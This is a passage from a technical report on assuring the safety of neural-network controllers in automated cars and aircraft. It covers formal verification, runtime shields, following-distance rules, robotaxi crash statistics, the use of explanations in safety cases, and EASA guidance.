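With explanations, the supervisors intervene in 60 crossings instead of 150, and would probably say that they trust the car more. They avoid 70 unnecessary interventions but miss 20 more mistakes. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how serious a missed mistake is, and at a junction it can kill someone. To detect such an effect, researchers have to record what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong, rather than rely on a questionnaire about trust.

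### Simulated rides and real danger

None of these studies put participants at risk. People watched animated scenes, answered questions about robots on a grid or sat in a simulator. Participants in Omeiza and colleagues' study could not take control, so they only reported whether they felt like doing so. Someone who feels that way in a study might freeze in a real car, or grab the wheel too soon and cause a crash.

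The errors were also unrealistically frequent. On the ride with the most mistakes, participants heard 12 wrong announcements in under five minutes. Someone supervising a good automated car might go months without hearing one, and by then may no longer be listening. An experiment that lasts less than an hour cannot show whether explanations keep people alert over months or whether people start to ignore them.

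Most participants were students, university staff or members of the public, so the results may apply to passengers but not to accident investigators or certification engineers, who have technical training.

The studies also did not test conflicting conventions. The driving studies explained one car's behaviour, and the robot studies explained a team that cooperated on shared tasks. Researchers could tell participants that one fleet follows the give-way-to-the-right rule and the other follows the first-arrival rule, then ask what happens when cars from the two fleets meet. Participants might understand each rule and still not foresee the conflict.

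## Evidence for safety that does not rely on explanation

Engineers can gain assurance about car A's safety without being able to explain its network. They can prove that the network never chooses a certain action in a certain range of situations, add a separate component that overrides dangerous actions, or count the car's crashes over many miles. The assurance from each method depends on how car B behaves.

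### Proving what a network will do

A verifier is a program that checks a network on every input in a region at once, even if there are infinitely many, whereas a test checks only one. The engineer supplies the network, the region and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the region. The verifier then proves that the condition holds, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

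Suppose a tiny network receives *x*, the number of seconds by which car B will reach the junction after car A, with a minus sign if car B will be first. Car A goes if the network's score reaches 1.5. The network has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), score = h₁ + h₂

The engineer wants a proof that car A never goes when the two arrivals are within a second of each other, so the score must stay below 1.5 for every *x* from −1 to 1.

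1. The verifier works out the range of each unit. Both lie between 0 and 1.
2. It adds the ranges, so the score lies between 0 and 2. This proves nothing, because 2 is above 1.5. The calculation has ignored the fact that the two units are never positive together.
3. It splits the region at zero. When *x* is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and the score is at most 1. The other half gives the same limit.
4. Both halves meet the condition, so it holds over the whole region.

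Leading verifiers calculate much tighter bounds but still split the problem into pieces when the bounds are too loose. Each unit they split on can double the number of pieces, which makes large networks hard to verify.

The best-known early case came from aviation. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of mid-air collisions and advise how to avoid them, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The advice comes from tables calculated in advance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce them in far less memory. The networks do not reproduce the tables perfectly, which raises the question of whether any of their errors are dangerous.

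*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a verifier that analysed 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and selects one of five possible advisories. One condition was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The verifier proved some conditions and found counterexamples to others. Some checks took hours, and a few never finished.

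The same 45 networks are now among the smaller problems in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 186 ACAS Xu problems share a six-hour time limit, an average of just under two minutes each. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. The Tartu policy has 638,000, well within that range.

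The difficulty depends on the region of inputs to be verified as well as on size. A typical problem for an image classifier covers small changes to a single picture. A proof that slight noise in one camera frame cannot change car A's decision does not cover the next frame, let alone every junction in Tartu.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a condition is proved, but according to its developer these reports are not strict proofs. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network.

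More importantly for traffic, most of these problems concern one network's output at one moment. To prove that car A keeps a safe distance for ten seconds, a verifier has to analyze the whole control loop over that time. Some tools can do this, but they need a model of how car B moves, and the proof holds only for the movements that the model allows. If the model lets car B do anything physically possible, car A may have no safe action, because car B could hit it even if it were stationary.

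Two networks that each pass verification can also fail when used together. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on, and each network has been proved to advise a turn, either left or right. The aircraft separate if both turn right, but if one turns right and the other left, they move towards the same side and may still collide. Existing airliner systems avoid the equivalent problem by exchanging messages, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

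The competition's new format for writing conditions, VNN-LIB 2.0, can refer to several networks at once. Engineers could use it to state that car A's network and car B's network never both output "go" at the same junction, but they would need both companies' networks to check it.

### Blocking dangerous actions during operation

A runtime monitor, or shield, sits between the controller and the car's brakes, steering and throttle. When the controller proposes an action, the shield computes where it could lead. If the car would still have a safe way out afterwards, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes a safer one. This works even if the controller is an opaque network, because the shield needs only the proposed action from it. The shield also needs the positions of other cars, so if the sensors have missed a car, the shield will usually miss it too.

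With several agents, the result depends on how much each shield can observe and control. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compares one central shield that checks the joint action with several shields that each cover part of the environment. If both cars at the junction were about to go, a central shield would detect this and make one wait.

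Cars from rival companies would more likely carry their own shields. Each shield might forbid its car to enter a junction while another car is inside. But if two cars were about to enter an empty junction, both shields would let them, and the cars could collide. A stricter rule that forbids entry while another car is approaching would make both cars wait indefinitely, so the shields, like the controllers, need a shared convention.

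The action a shield substitutes can also be unsafe. Most shields for cars fall back on braking, which is usually safe on a quiet street but can be dangerous on a motorway. If the unofficial account of the Wuhan stoppage is right, a fallback of this kind left cars standing on main roads.

Barrier functions do a similar job for quantities that change smoothly, such as distance. The engineer defines a function *h* that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may let *h* shrink, but only at a rate that falls as the limit gets closer:

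dh/dt ≥ −k · h

Suppose cars A and B approach each other on a narrow street and must stay at least 2 metres apart. They are 12 metres apart, so *h* is 10. If *k* is 0.5 per second, the gap may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. At 4 metres apart, *h* is 2 and the gap may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. The permitted closing speed reaches zero at 2 metres, so the cars never get closer than that, provided they can slow down as quickly as the rule requires.

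If two cars 12 metres apart are each moving towards the other at 4 metres per second, they are closing at 8, which is 3 more than the safety condition allows. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) divides the correction between the robots in each pair. With equal shares, each car slows to 2.5 metres per second. If car B has no barrier function and keeps going at 4, car A has to slow to 1. If each company assumes that the other car will make the whole correction, neither car slows and the condition is violated.

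### A safe following distance

Engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules for driving called responsibility-sensitive safety (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Self-driving Cars*, 2017). A monitor can enforce these rules on any controller. The simplest sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)² / 2b − u² / 2B

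Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car in front suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, *B*, while the car behind keeps accelerating at *a* throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at no less than *b*.

Take both cars at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² for the car behind, and at most 8 m/s² for the car in front:

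- During the response time, the car behind travels 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second.
- It then needs 16² / 8 = 32 metres to stop.
- The car in front travels 15² / 16 = 14.1 metres before it stops.

The safe gap is 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres. If the car behind can brake at only 3 m/s², perhaps because of worn tyres, it needs 42.7 metres to stop instead of 32, and the safe gap grows to about 36.4 metres.

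Given the assumptions, the guarantee is a matter of arithmetic, and it holds whatever network drives the car behind. But one of those assumptions concerns the car in front, which belongs to somebody else. The table shows what happens if car A keeps a gap of 25.7 metres and the car in front stops faster than expected:

| Car in front | Gap that car A needed | Result with 25.7 metres |
|---|---|---|
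| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | Car A stops just in time |
| Brakes at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | Car A hits it at 4.7 m/s |
| Stops dead, for example by hitting a lorry | 39.8 m | Car A hits it at 10.6 m/s |

A company could assume that the car in front can stop instantly, but its cars would then need gaps of nearly 40 metres in city traffic, and other drivers would pull into those gaps. Even a gap of 25.7 metres has room for another car, and when one cuts in, car A has no guarantee of safety until it has dropped back far enough.

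The assumption also applies to car A's own brakes. If the car behind car A sets its following distance under the same assumption, it relies on car A never braking harder than 8 m/s². A new emergency-braking function that reaches 10 m/s² could protect car A from hitting the car in front but break the guarantee for the car behind.

### The rule of three

Proofs and monitors both rely on assumptions about other road users. Crash statistics avoid these assumptions by measuring what happened in real traffic, but they require a great many miles of driving.

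Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a failure, and let *p* be the unknown probability of a failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the probability of such a record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If *p* were larger than about 3/*n*, the chance of a record with no failures would be less than 5 per cent. The fleet's owner can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

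Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that an automated fleet does no worse, its owner would need

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. A single death along the way raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. The answer also depends on the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, which gives 214 to 273 million miles.

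### Robotaxi crash records

Waymo's fleet has now covered about that distance. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It still considers this too little to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. The comparisons it does publish concern more common outcomes:

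| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are rough calculations from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (about 183, 80 and 3), with the human benchmark taken as exact. The last interval is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes.

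The benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

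Crashes between vehicles at intersections show the largest reduction in numbers. Waymo had 15 that caused an injury, 96 per cent fewer than the benchmark of 404. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, also found a 96 per cent reduction, with a 95 per cent interval from 87 to 99. In the newer data, rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent below the benchmark.

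Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. The likely reason for the difference is that a car has less control over what happens behind it.

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), so their study is a useful check on Waymo's own analysis. They read each crash report and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. With 64 crashes, the approximate 95 per cent interval for that reduction is 60 to 76 per cent.

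The results varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

One objection to comparisons like these is that robotaxis are often empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from several operators and found nobody inside in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes with human drivers. When the robotaxi had people inside, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone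 is inside. Airbag crashes have fallen by a similar amount, so empty seats probably explain only part of the benefit.

Some biases instead make robotaxis look worse. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is not always a sign of a serious crash. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's did.

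The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for asking whether replacing the average driver reduces crashes, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Analysts also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

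Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. Crash rates also leave out harm that occurs without a collision, such as when an ambulance loses several minutes behind a stopped robotaxi.

### Why a good record can go out of date

A crash record reflects the software that was driving when the crashes were recorded. Waymo pools the data from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few crashes to compare. The pooled figure is a fair measure of the fleet's effect on crashes so far, but a bad update could go unnoticed in it for some time.

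Suppose a new release drives 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. By the rule of three, its rate of such crashes is below 0.3 per million miles with 95% confidence. The human benchmark is 0.21, so this record would not show that the release is safer than human drivers, which would take about 14 million miles without such a crash. Less serious injuries give earlier warning. At the pooled rate, we would expect about seven in 10 million miles, so 20 would be alarming, but nine could easily be chance.

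Waymo therefore tests each release before it goes on the road and uses the crash record to check whether the testing works. The testing has many changes to cover. In summer 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless service in four more cities, starting to drive a new model of car, and planning driverless tests on freeways in Dallas. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends that any safety assessment state where a system is prone to problems and how software updates could change those areas.

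Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how quickly unfamiliar conditions use up a safety margin. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs and may miss at most 2 in 1,000. With 100,000 test images, it passes at 99.99 per cent confidence if it misses fewer than 149. But some images on the road will come from conditions the test did not cover, such as a new design of sign. Since nobody knows how the network will do on those, Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails:

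p(failure) ≤ p(test)(1 − p(new)) + p(new)

If 5 images in 10,000 are of this kind, the failure rate in the test has to be at most 15 in 10,000 instead of 20. If more than 20 in 10,000 are of this kind, even a test with no failures is not enough.

A change in traffic can weaken the record too, as when fleet B's cars joined fleet A's in the earlier example. Dong and colleagues calculate a network's overall failure rate by dividing its possible inputs into small groups. They estimate the failure rate in each group and weight it by how often that group occurs in use, which engineers call the operational profile. The same sum works for car A's crossings, with invented figures:

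| Car A meets | Crashes per million crossings | Share of crossings last year | Share this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car that follows the same convention | 1 | 99% | 90% |
| A car that follows another convention | 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| **Overall rate per million** | | **11** | **101** |

Car A's crash rate rises about ninefold, so anyone using last year's record has to check that the traffic mix is still similar.

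### A hundred speed controllers near Nashville

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium put 100 cars with partly learned speed control into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to reduce stop-and-go waves. The consortium is a group of university researchers working with car makers and Tennessee's transport department. Stop-and-go waves begin when one driver brakes slightly and each driver behind brakes a little harder, until traffic far behind comes to a halt. A car can absorb part of the wave by leaving a slightly larger gap and holding a steadier speed.

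The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small network in a simulator built from recordings of that motorway. The network used the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. On the road, it chose settings for the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which operated the throttle and brakes. A person at the wheel could take over. The cars did not need to communicate with one another, and surrounding drivers did not need to do anything new.

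*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), by researchers at Berkeley, reports a trend of 15 to 20 per cent lower energy use around the controlled cars. The researchers estimated this from roadside camera recordings and a fuel consumption model, and they caution that precise measurement from so much video is difficult.

The arrangement was a sensible way to test an opaque controller, because a poor choice by the network still had to pass through a conventional system and a human driver. For the same reason, the trial does not show that the network would be safe without them. The network controlled only speed, so it never had to change lanes or settle who goes first at a junction.

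The trial was also far too short to measure crash risk. At a generous 200 miles per car on each of five days, the fleet would have covered 100,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 0.4 police-reportable crashes over that distance at the human rate in the IIHS study. Even with no crashes, the trial would show only that the fleet's rate was below 30 per million miles, about seven times the human rate.

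## Using an explanation as evidence in a safety case

Crash records, proofs and monitors provide evidence about car A without an explanation of its network. A developer who adds an explanation to the safety case therefore has to show which claim it supports. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sorts the evidence for a learned component into four categories: measured failure rates, analysis of the model's weaknesses, safeguards during operation, and improvements to the design. Burton puts explanations in the second category and warns that they may not directly measure anything that leads to failures. For example, a heat map of the inputs that a network got wrong can help a developer work out why it failed, but not how often it will fail on the road.

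### Method, context and format

Ward and Habli set out the argument for an explanation as a pattern, which is a reusable outline with blanks for the details of a particular system. The top claim is that the model is interpretable enough in its intended context, and it depends on three others:

- **Right method.** The method gives the type of explanation that the purpose requires, and the explanation is faithful enough to the model.
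- **Right context.** The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in a setting where they can use it.
- **Right format.** The audience can understand it.

Ward and Habli give faithfulness its own sub-claim because an explanation can satisfy its audience and still be false.

Ward and Habli's worked example is the DeepMind system for eye disease. The method is the system's two-step structure, and the format includes the map of the retina. The audience is retinal clinicians, who see the map in the clinic alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli count the method as faithful by definition, because the structure shown to clinicians is the structure of the system. That supports a claim about the order of the steps, but not about the reasons for a particular diagnosis.

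The right time for an explanation also depends on the system. Ward and Habli suggest that a diagnostic tool may have to explain every prediction, while an automated vehicle may need to provide an explanation only after an incident.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) argues that improving an explanation's quality does not help if the explanation is the wrong type. The four NVIDIA researchers drew 19 criteria from three road-vehicle standards and one guidance document, then considered whether six kinds of explanation could in principle meet them. To identify hazards, for example, engineers need a chain of causes from a road condition to dangerous behaviour, but SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to an output, gives them a ranked list. The researchers judged that only causal methods could supply what engineers need to identify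 hazards, manage data and investigate incidents. However, they did the scoring themselves, and they acknowledge that other readings of the standards would favour causal methods less.

An explanation of the right type can still be wrong. The same researchers altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or brightness, and fitted a causal model to the results. At their strictest statistical threshold, the model linked only three of the seven alterations to changes in the planned path, but a simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips found an effect for all seven. In one clip, extra brightness came with a planned path off by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible reasons, and the causal model's diagnosis identified a symptom rather than a cause.

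### Evidence from a ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) uses several explanation methods in a safety argument for one clinical model. The model is a neural network that uses 25 features of the patient and the treatment to predict whether a patient on a ventilator will be ready to come off it within the next hour. The safety requirement was that this prediction should be timely, because a patient who comes off too early may urgently need the breathing tube back, while one who stays on too long risks complications such as pneumonia.

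The team chose a neural network because it distinguished between the two groups of patients better than more readable models did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.81 for a decision tree. They then used three explanation methods to support different parts of the argument:

| Method | Finding | Claim it supported |
|---|---|---|
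| Influential training cases | Some patients whose weaning had failed made a prediction worse | The choice of training data was sound |
| DeepLIFT scores | Sedation and oxygen supply mattered most, while age, gender and ethnicity hardly mattered | Predictions depend on clinically relevant factors |
| Counterfactuals | Each of three altered versions of one patient needed at least five changes to reverse the prediction | The prediction for this patient is robust |

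The team used the training cases to help decide whether to include patients who had needed the tube back within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a patient whom only the first network had wrongly predicted was ready. They estimated how much this error would change if each training case counted for slightly more. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients whose weaning had failed, so the team left this group out. The evidence is modest because it comes from one wrong prediction, but it gave the developers a documented reason for their choice.

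The DeepLIFT scores supported the claim because clinicians could compare the scores with a published checklist for weaning. But the scores were averages over the whole dataset, so the score for age could be close to zero even if the network relied heavily on age for a few patients.

The counterfactuals are the weakest of the three. All of them included a successful breathing trial, which makes clinical sense. But three examples do not rule out a smaller change that would reverse the prediction, and Jia and colleagues say that one patient is too few to establish robustness.

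They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. They leave others to establish the quality of the data and the correctness of the software, and they expect approval will often require clinical trials. They also point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure an explanation's quality, and that explanations describe a model's decisions without justifying them.

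### From one patient to two cars

Some of this also applies to car A. If its controller learned by imitation, engineers could trace a bad decision to the recordings that influenced it most. They could also check that the decision depends on car B's position and speed but not its colour.

Clinicians have up to an hour to consider the ventilator model's prediction, and they can reject it. Car A chooses an action every tenth of a second, and nobody reviews the choice before the car acts on it. People can therefore judge the reasons for its actions only before deployment or after the event.

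The ventilator model also does not have to coordinate with a model at another hospital. In the two-fleet example, feature scores would show that fleet A's cars respond to which side another car comes from, while fleet B's respond to which car arrived first. A traffic engineer could reasonably approve both conventions, but they conflict when the fleets meet at a junction. The check that supported a claim about the ventilator model would therefore miss this danger.

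Counterfactuals are also more difficult in traffic. Engineers need only car A's controller and a recording of car B to find out whether car A would have yielded if car B had arrived earlier. But whether the cars would still have crashed also depends on how car B would have responded. A company can therefore produce good evidence about its own car's choices without a competitor's help, but not about the outcome of those choices.

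### The place of interpretability in AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers through building a safety case for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide what the component must do to keep the whole system safe.
2. Turn this into requirements that engineers can test on the model.
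3. Collect suitable data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it independently, with data its developers have not seen.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the system.

The AMLAS process is thorough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 documents and other items of evidence.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give examples of requirements that a component can clearly fail. Their stop-sign detector must find the sign in 95 per cent of video frames that have one on the car's planned path within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

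AMLAS always requires evidence of performance and robustness. Interpretability is optional, and Hawkins and colleagues call it a "soft constraint". Developers may make it a safety requirement only if they clearly link it to a safety outcome. This condition is sensible because an explanation that nobody uses to prevent harm doesn't make a system safer. Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing interpretability with the people who will use the explanations. For example, clinicians could look at the retinal maps without the diagnoses to check that the maps make sense on their own.

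AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

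| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| 250 starts close to the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues judged that the vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials, but met only the collision limit when it started near the obstacle. With 250 trials, the shortfall in missions completed could be due to chance. The time spent in unsafe zones is stronger evidence of a problem, and even the average of 15.5 steps does not show that every mission stayed under 20. The results near the obstacle are another reason to report separately how faithful an explanation is in near-collisions.

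AMLAS covers a single component. SACE, York's guidance for whole systems, also requires developers to consider how the vehicle interacts with others around it, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation.

### A requirement that car A could fail

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, observe that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. The requirement "the system shall be explainable" has the same problem, because a developer could argue that any message on a screen meets it and no test result would prove otherwise.

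A testable requirement for car A might read as follows, with invented figures:

> After any crossing in which car A and another car pass through the same point within one second of each other, the system shall report to the operating company's incident reviewer whether car A went or yielded, and how much earlier or later the other car would have had to arrive for car A to do the opposite. This statement shall be one sentence long and reach the reviewer's desk within 15 minutes. At least 95 per cent of statements shall be correct to within 0.2 seconds. This limit applies separately to cars whose controllers car A encountered in training and to cars whose controllers it did not. After reading a statement, reviewers shall correctly predict car A's choice in altered versions of the crossing at least 90 per cent of the time.

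The reviewer decides whether to keep the fleet away from similar junctions. The time limit is short because every car may have the same fault. A typical statement would be "Car A went, and would have yielded if the other car had arrived 0.6 seconds earlier."

Engineers could test the statements in four steps:

1. Collect 300 near-collisions with familiar controllers and 300 with unfamiliar ones, including some that follow a different convention. Each must come from a separate crossing, and most will have to come from simulation.
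2. Have the system produce a statement for each one.
3. Run car A's exact software again on each recording, with the other car's arrival shifted to 0.2 seconds either side of the stated change. In the example, car A should still go when the other car arrives 0.4 seconds earlier, and yield when it arrives 0.8 seconds earlier. Its choice is whatever it is doing at the last moment when it could still stop before the junction.
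4. Fail the system if more than 8 of the 300 statements in either group are wrong. A late or missing statement counts as wrong.

The limit is 8 because, if 5 per cent of all statements were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain 8 or fewer wrong ones only about 3 per cent of the time. A pass therefore gives more than 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the system's statements for that group are wrong. Developers would need to aim for more than 95 per cent accuracy, though, because a system that was right 97 per cent of the time would fail more often than it passed.

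If the system's explanation is that no change in the other car's arrival time would have changed car A's choice, engineers can check this over a range of arrival times. They do not need the other company's controller, because the test concerns only car A's choice. A separate trial would test whether reviewers can predict car A's choices from the explanations.

Each part of the requirement corresponds to a part of Ward and Habli's pattern:

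| Part of the argument | What the requirement specifies | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of explanation | The change in arrival time that would reverse the choice | Reviewers need different information to decide whether to act |
| Faithfulness | 95% correct in near-collisions, for each group of partners | More than 8 wrong statements out of 300 |
| Audience and setting | The incident reviewer, at their desk | Only the developers have access |
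| Time | 15 minutes | Enough late statements to exceed the limit of 8 |
| Format | One sentence | Reviewers predict fewer than 90% of choices correctly |

### Claims that still need other evidence

Suppose after a near-collision the system correctly states that car A would have gone no matter how early the other car arrived. The reviewer has found a serious fault and can withdraw the fleet from similar junctions. The requirement therefore supports the claim that the company can find faulty decisions soon enough to limit the harm.

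The same statement counts against the claim that car A yields when it should. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, and recommend that developers include defeaters in the safety case and answer them. One true explanation can be a strong defeater, while hundreds of reassuring ones give the claim much weaker support, because car A may choose badly in a situation that none of them covers.

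The statements can also fail to reveal a fault in what car A's network bases its decisions on. The network might respond to the other car's shadow instead of the car itself. Moving that car in the recording also moves its shadow, so the statement about arrival times would be correct, but the reviewer would not learn that the network might fail on an overcast day.

Most of the safety case would still depend on other evidence:

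| Claim | What the statements contribute | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The company finds and limits faults quickly | Direct support | Records showing that reviewers receive the cases and act on them |
| Car A detects crossing cars in time | Occasional signs of a missed car | Sensor trials |
| Car A yields when it should | Defeaters in particular cases | Test crossings, proofs and crash records |
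| Car A can share junctions with other fleets | How its choice depends on their timing | Joint tests with their controllers, or an agreed convention |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing | A standard for acceptable risk, and measured crash rates |

Jia and colleagues advise developers to regenerate explanations whenever a model changes, so car A's company would have to repeat the test after each update to its network. When another company updates its cars, earlier statements about car A's choices remain true, but car A may start to have kinds of near-collision that the test did not include. Car A's company would then need to collect new cases with unfamiliar partners and rerun that part of the test.

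## What aviation and road-vehicle rules ask for

The 15-minute report on car A's choice was an invented example, and the real requirements are much broader. European aviation guidance treats explainability as a separate requirement, while the new United Nations rules for automated road vehicles focus on safety cases, recorded data and reports of what happens on the road. Several of these texts are still drafts, and some of the finished ones are not binding until a government or certifying authority applies them.

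### EASA's guidance on learned systems

EASA's 2024 *Concept Paper* is for companies that want approval to use machine learning in any part of civil aviation EASA regulates. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives rather than "definitive or detailed guidance". The paper is not legally binding, but EASA can include its objectives in a Certification Review Item, which records how a particular project will show that it meets the rules. A company may therefore have to meet them in practice to get approval.

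The paper grades systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system helps a person decide or act. A Level 2 system can act by itself under a person's supervision. A Level 3 system may act with nobody watching. The 2024 issue covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it would not cover an aircraft that chose its own actions as car A does.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from aviation companies, describes two kinds of explainability in the guidance. Development explainability lets engineers and certifiers trace and justify a model's behaviour. Operational explainability helps pilots and air traffic staff interpret its outputs as they work. A company might provide these by choosing a more interpretable design, drawing heat maps for a vision system, extracting rules from a network, or documenting how outputs relate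 to inputs. If the company still cannot fully understand the model's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

EASA does not ban opaque networks, but much depends on which additional measures it accepts. A runtime monitor, for example, could reduce the risk without making the network easier to understand. The suggested methods differ in value, and a heat map would be poor evidence until the company had tested whether it accurately reflects how the network produces its output.

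EASA also expects companies to record data from operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues list three uses for the recordings: monitoring whether people use the system safely, keeping the company's safety assessment up to date, and investigating accidents.

Most of the guidance concerns evidence of safety, because the usual evidence for aviation software doesn't work for neural networks. Engineers normally trace each line of code to a requirement and check that their tests exercise all of the code. If car A follows a written rule with one branch for yielding and another for going, they need at least two tests. Every input to a neural network exercises all its units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage while providing almost no evidence of safety.

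EASA's replacement, learning assurance, shifts the focus to data and performance. Developers have to test the model on independent data that reflect real operation and set a numerical limit on how much worse it may perform on new data. They also have to document each step from raw data to finished model so that engineers can trace a fault to its source.

Aviation engineers grade components by the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, and at lower levels only those trained by offline supervised learning (training on labelled examples before the system enters service). A network trained to imitate recorded pilots would meet the training condition, but one of the same size and shape trained by trial and error would not.

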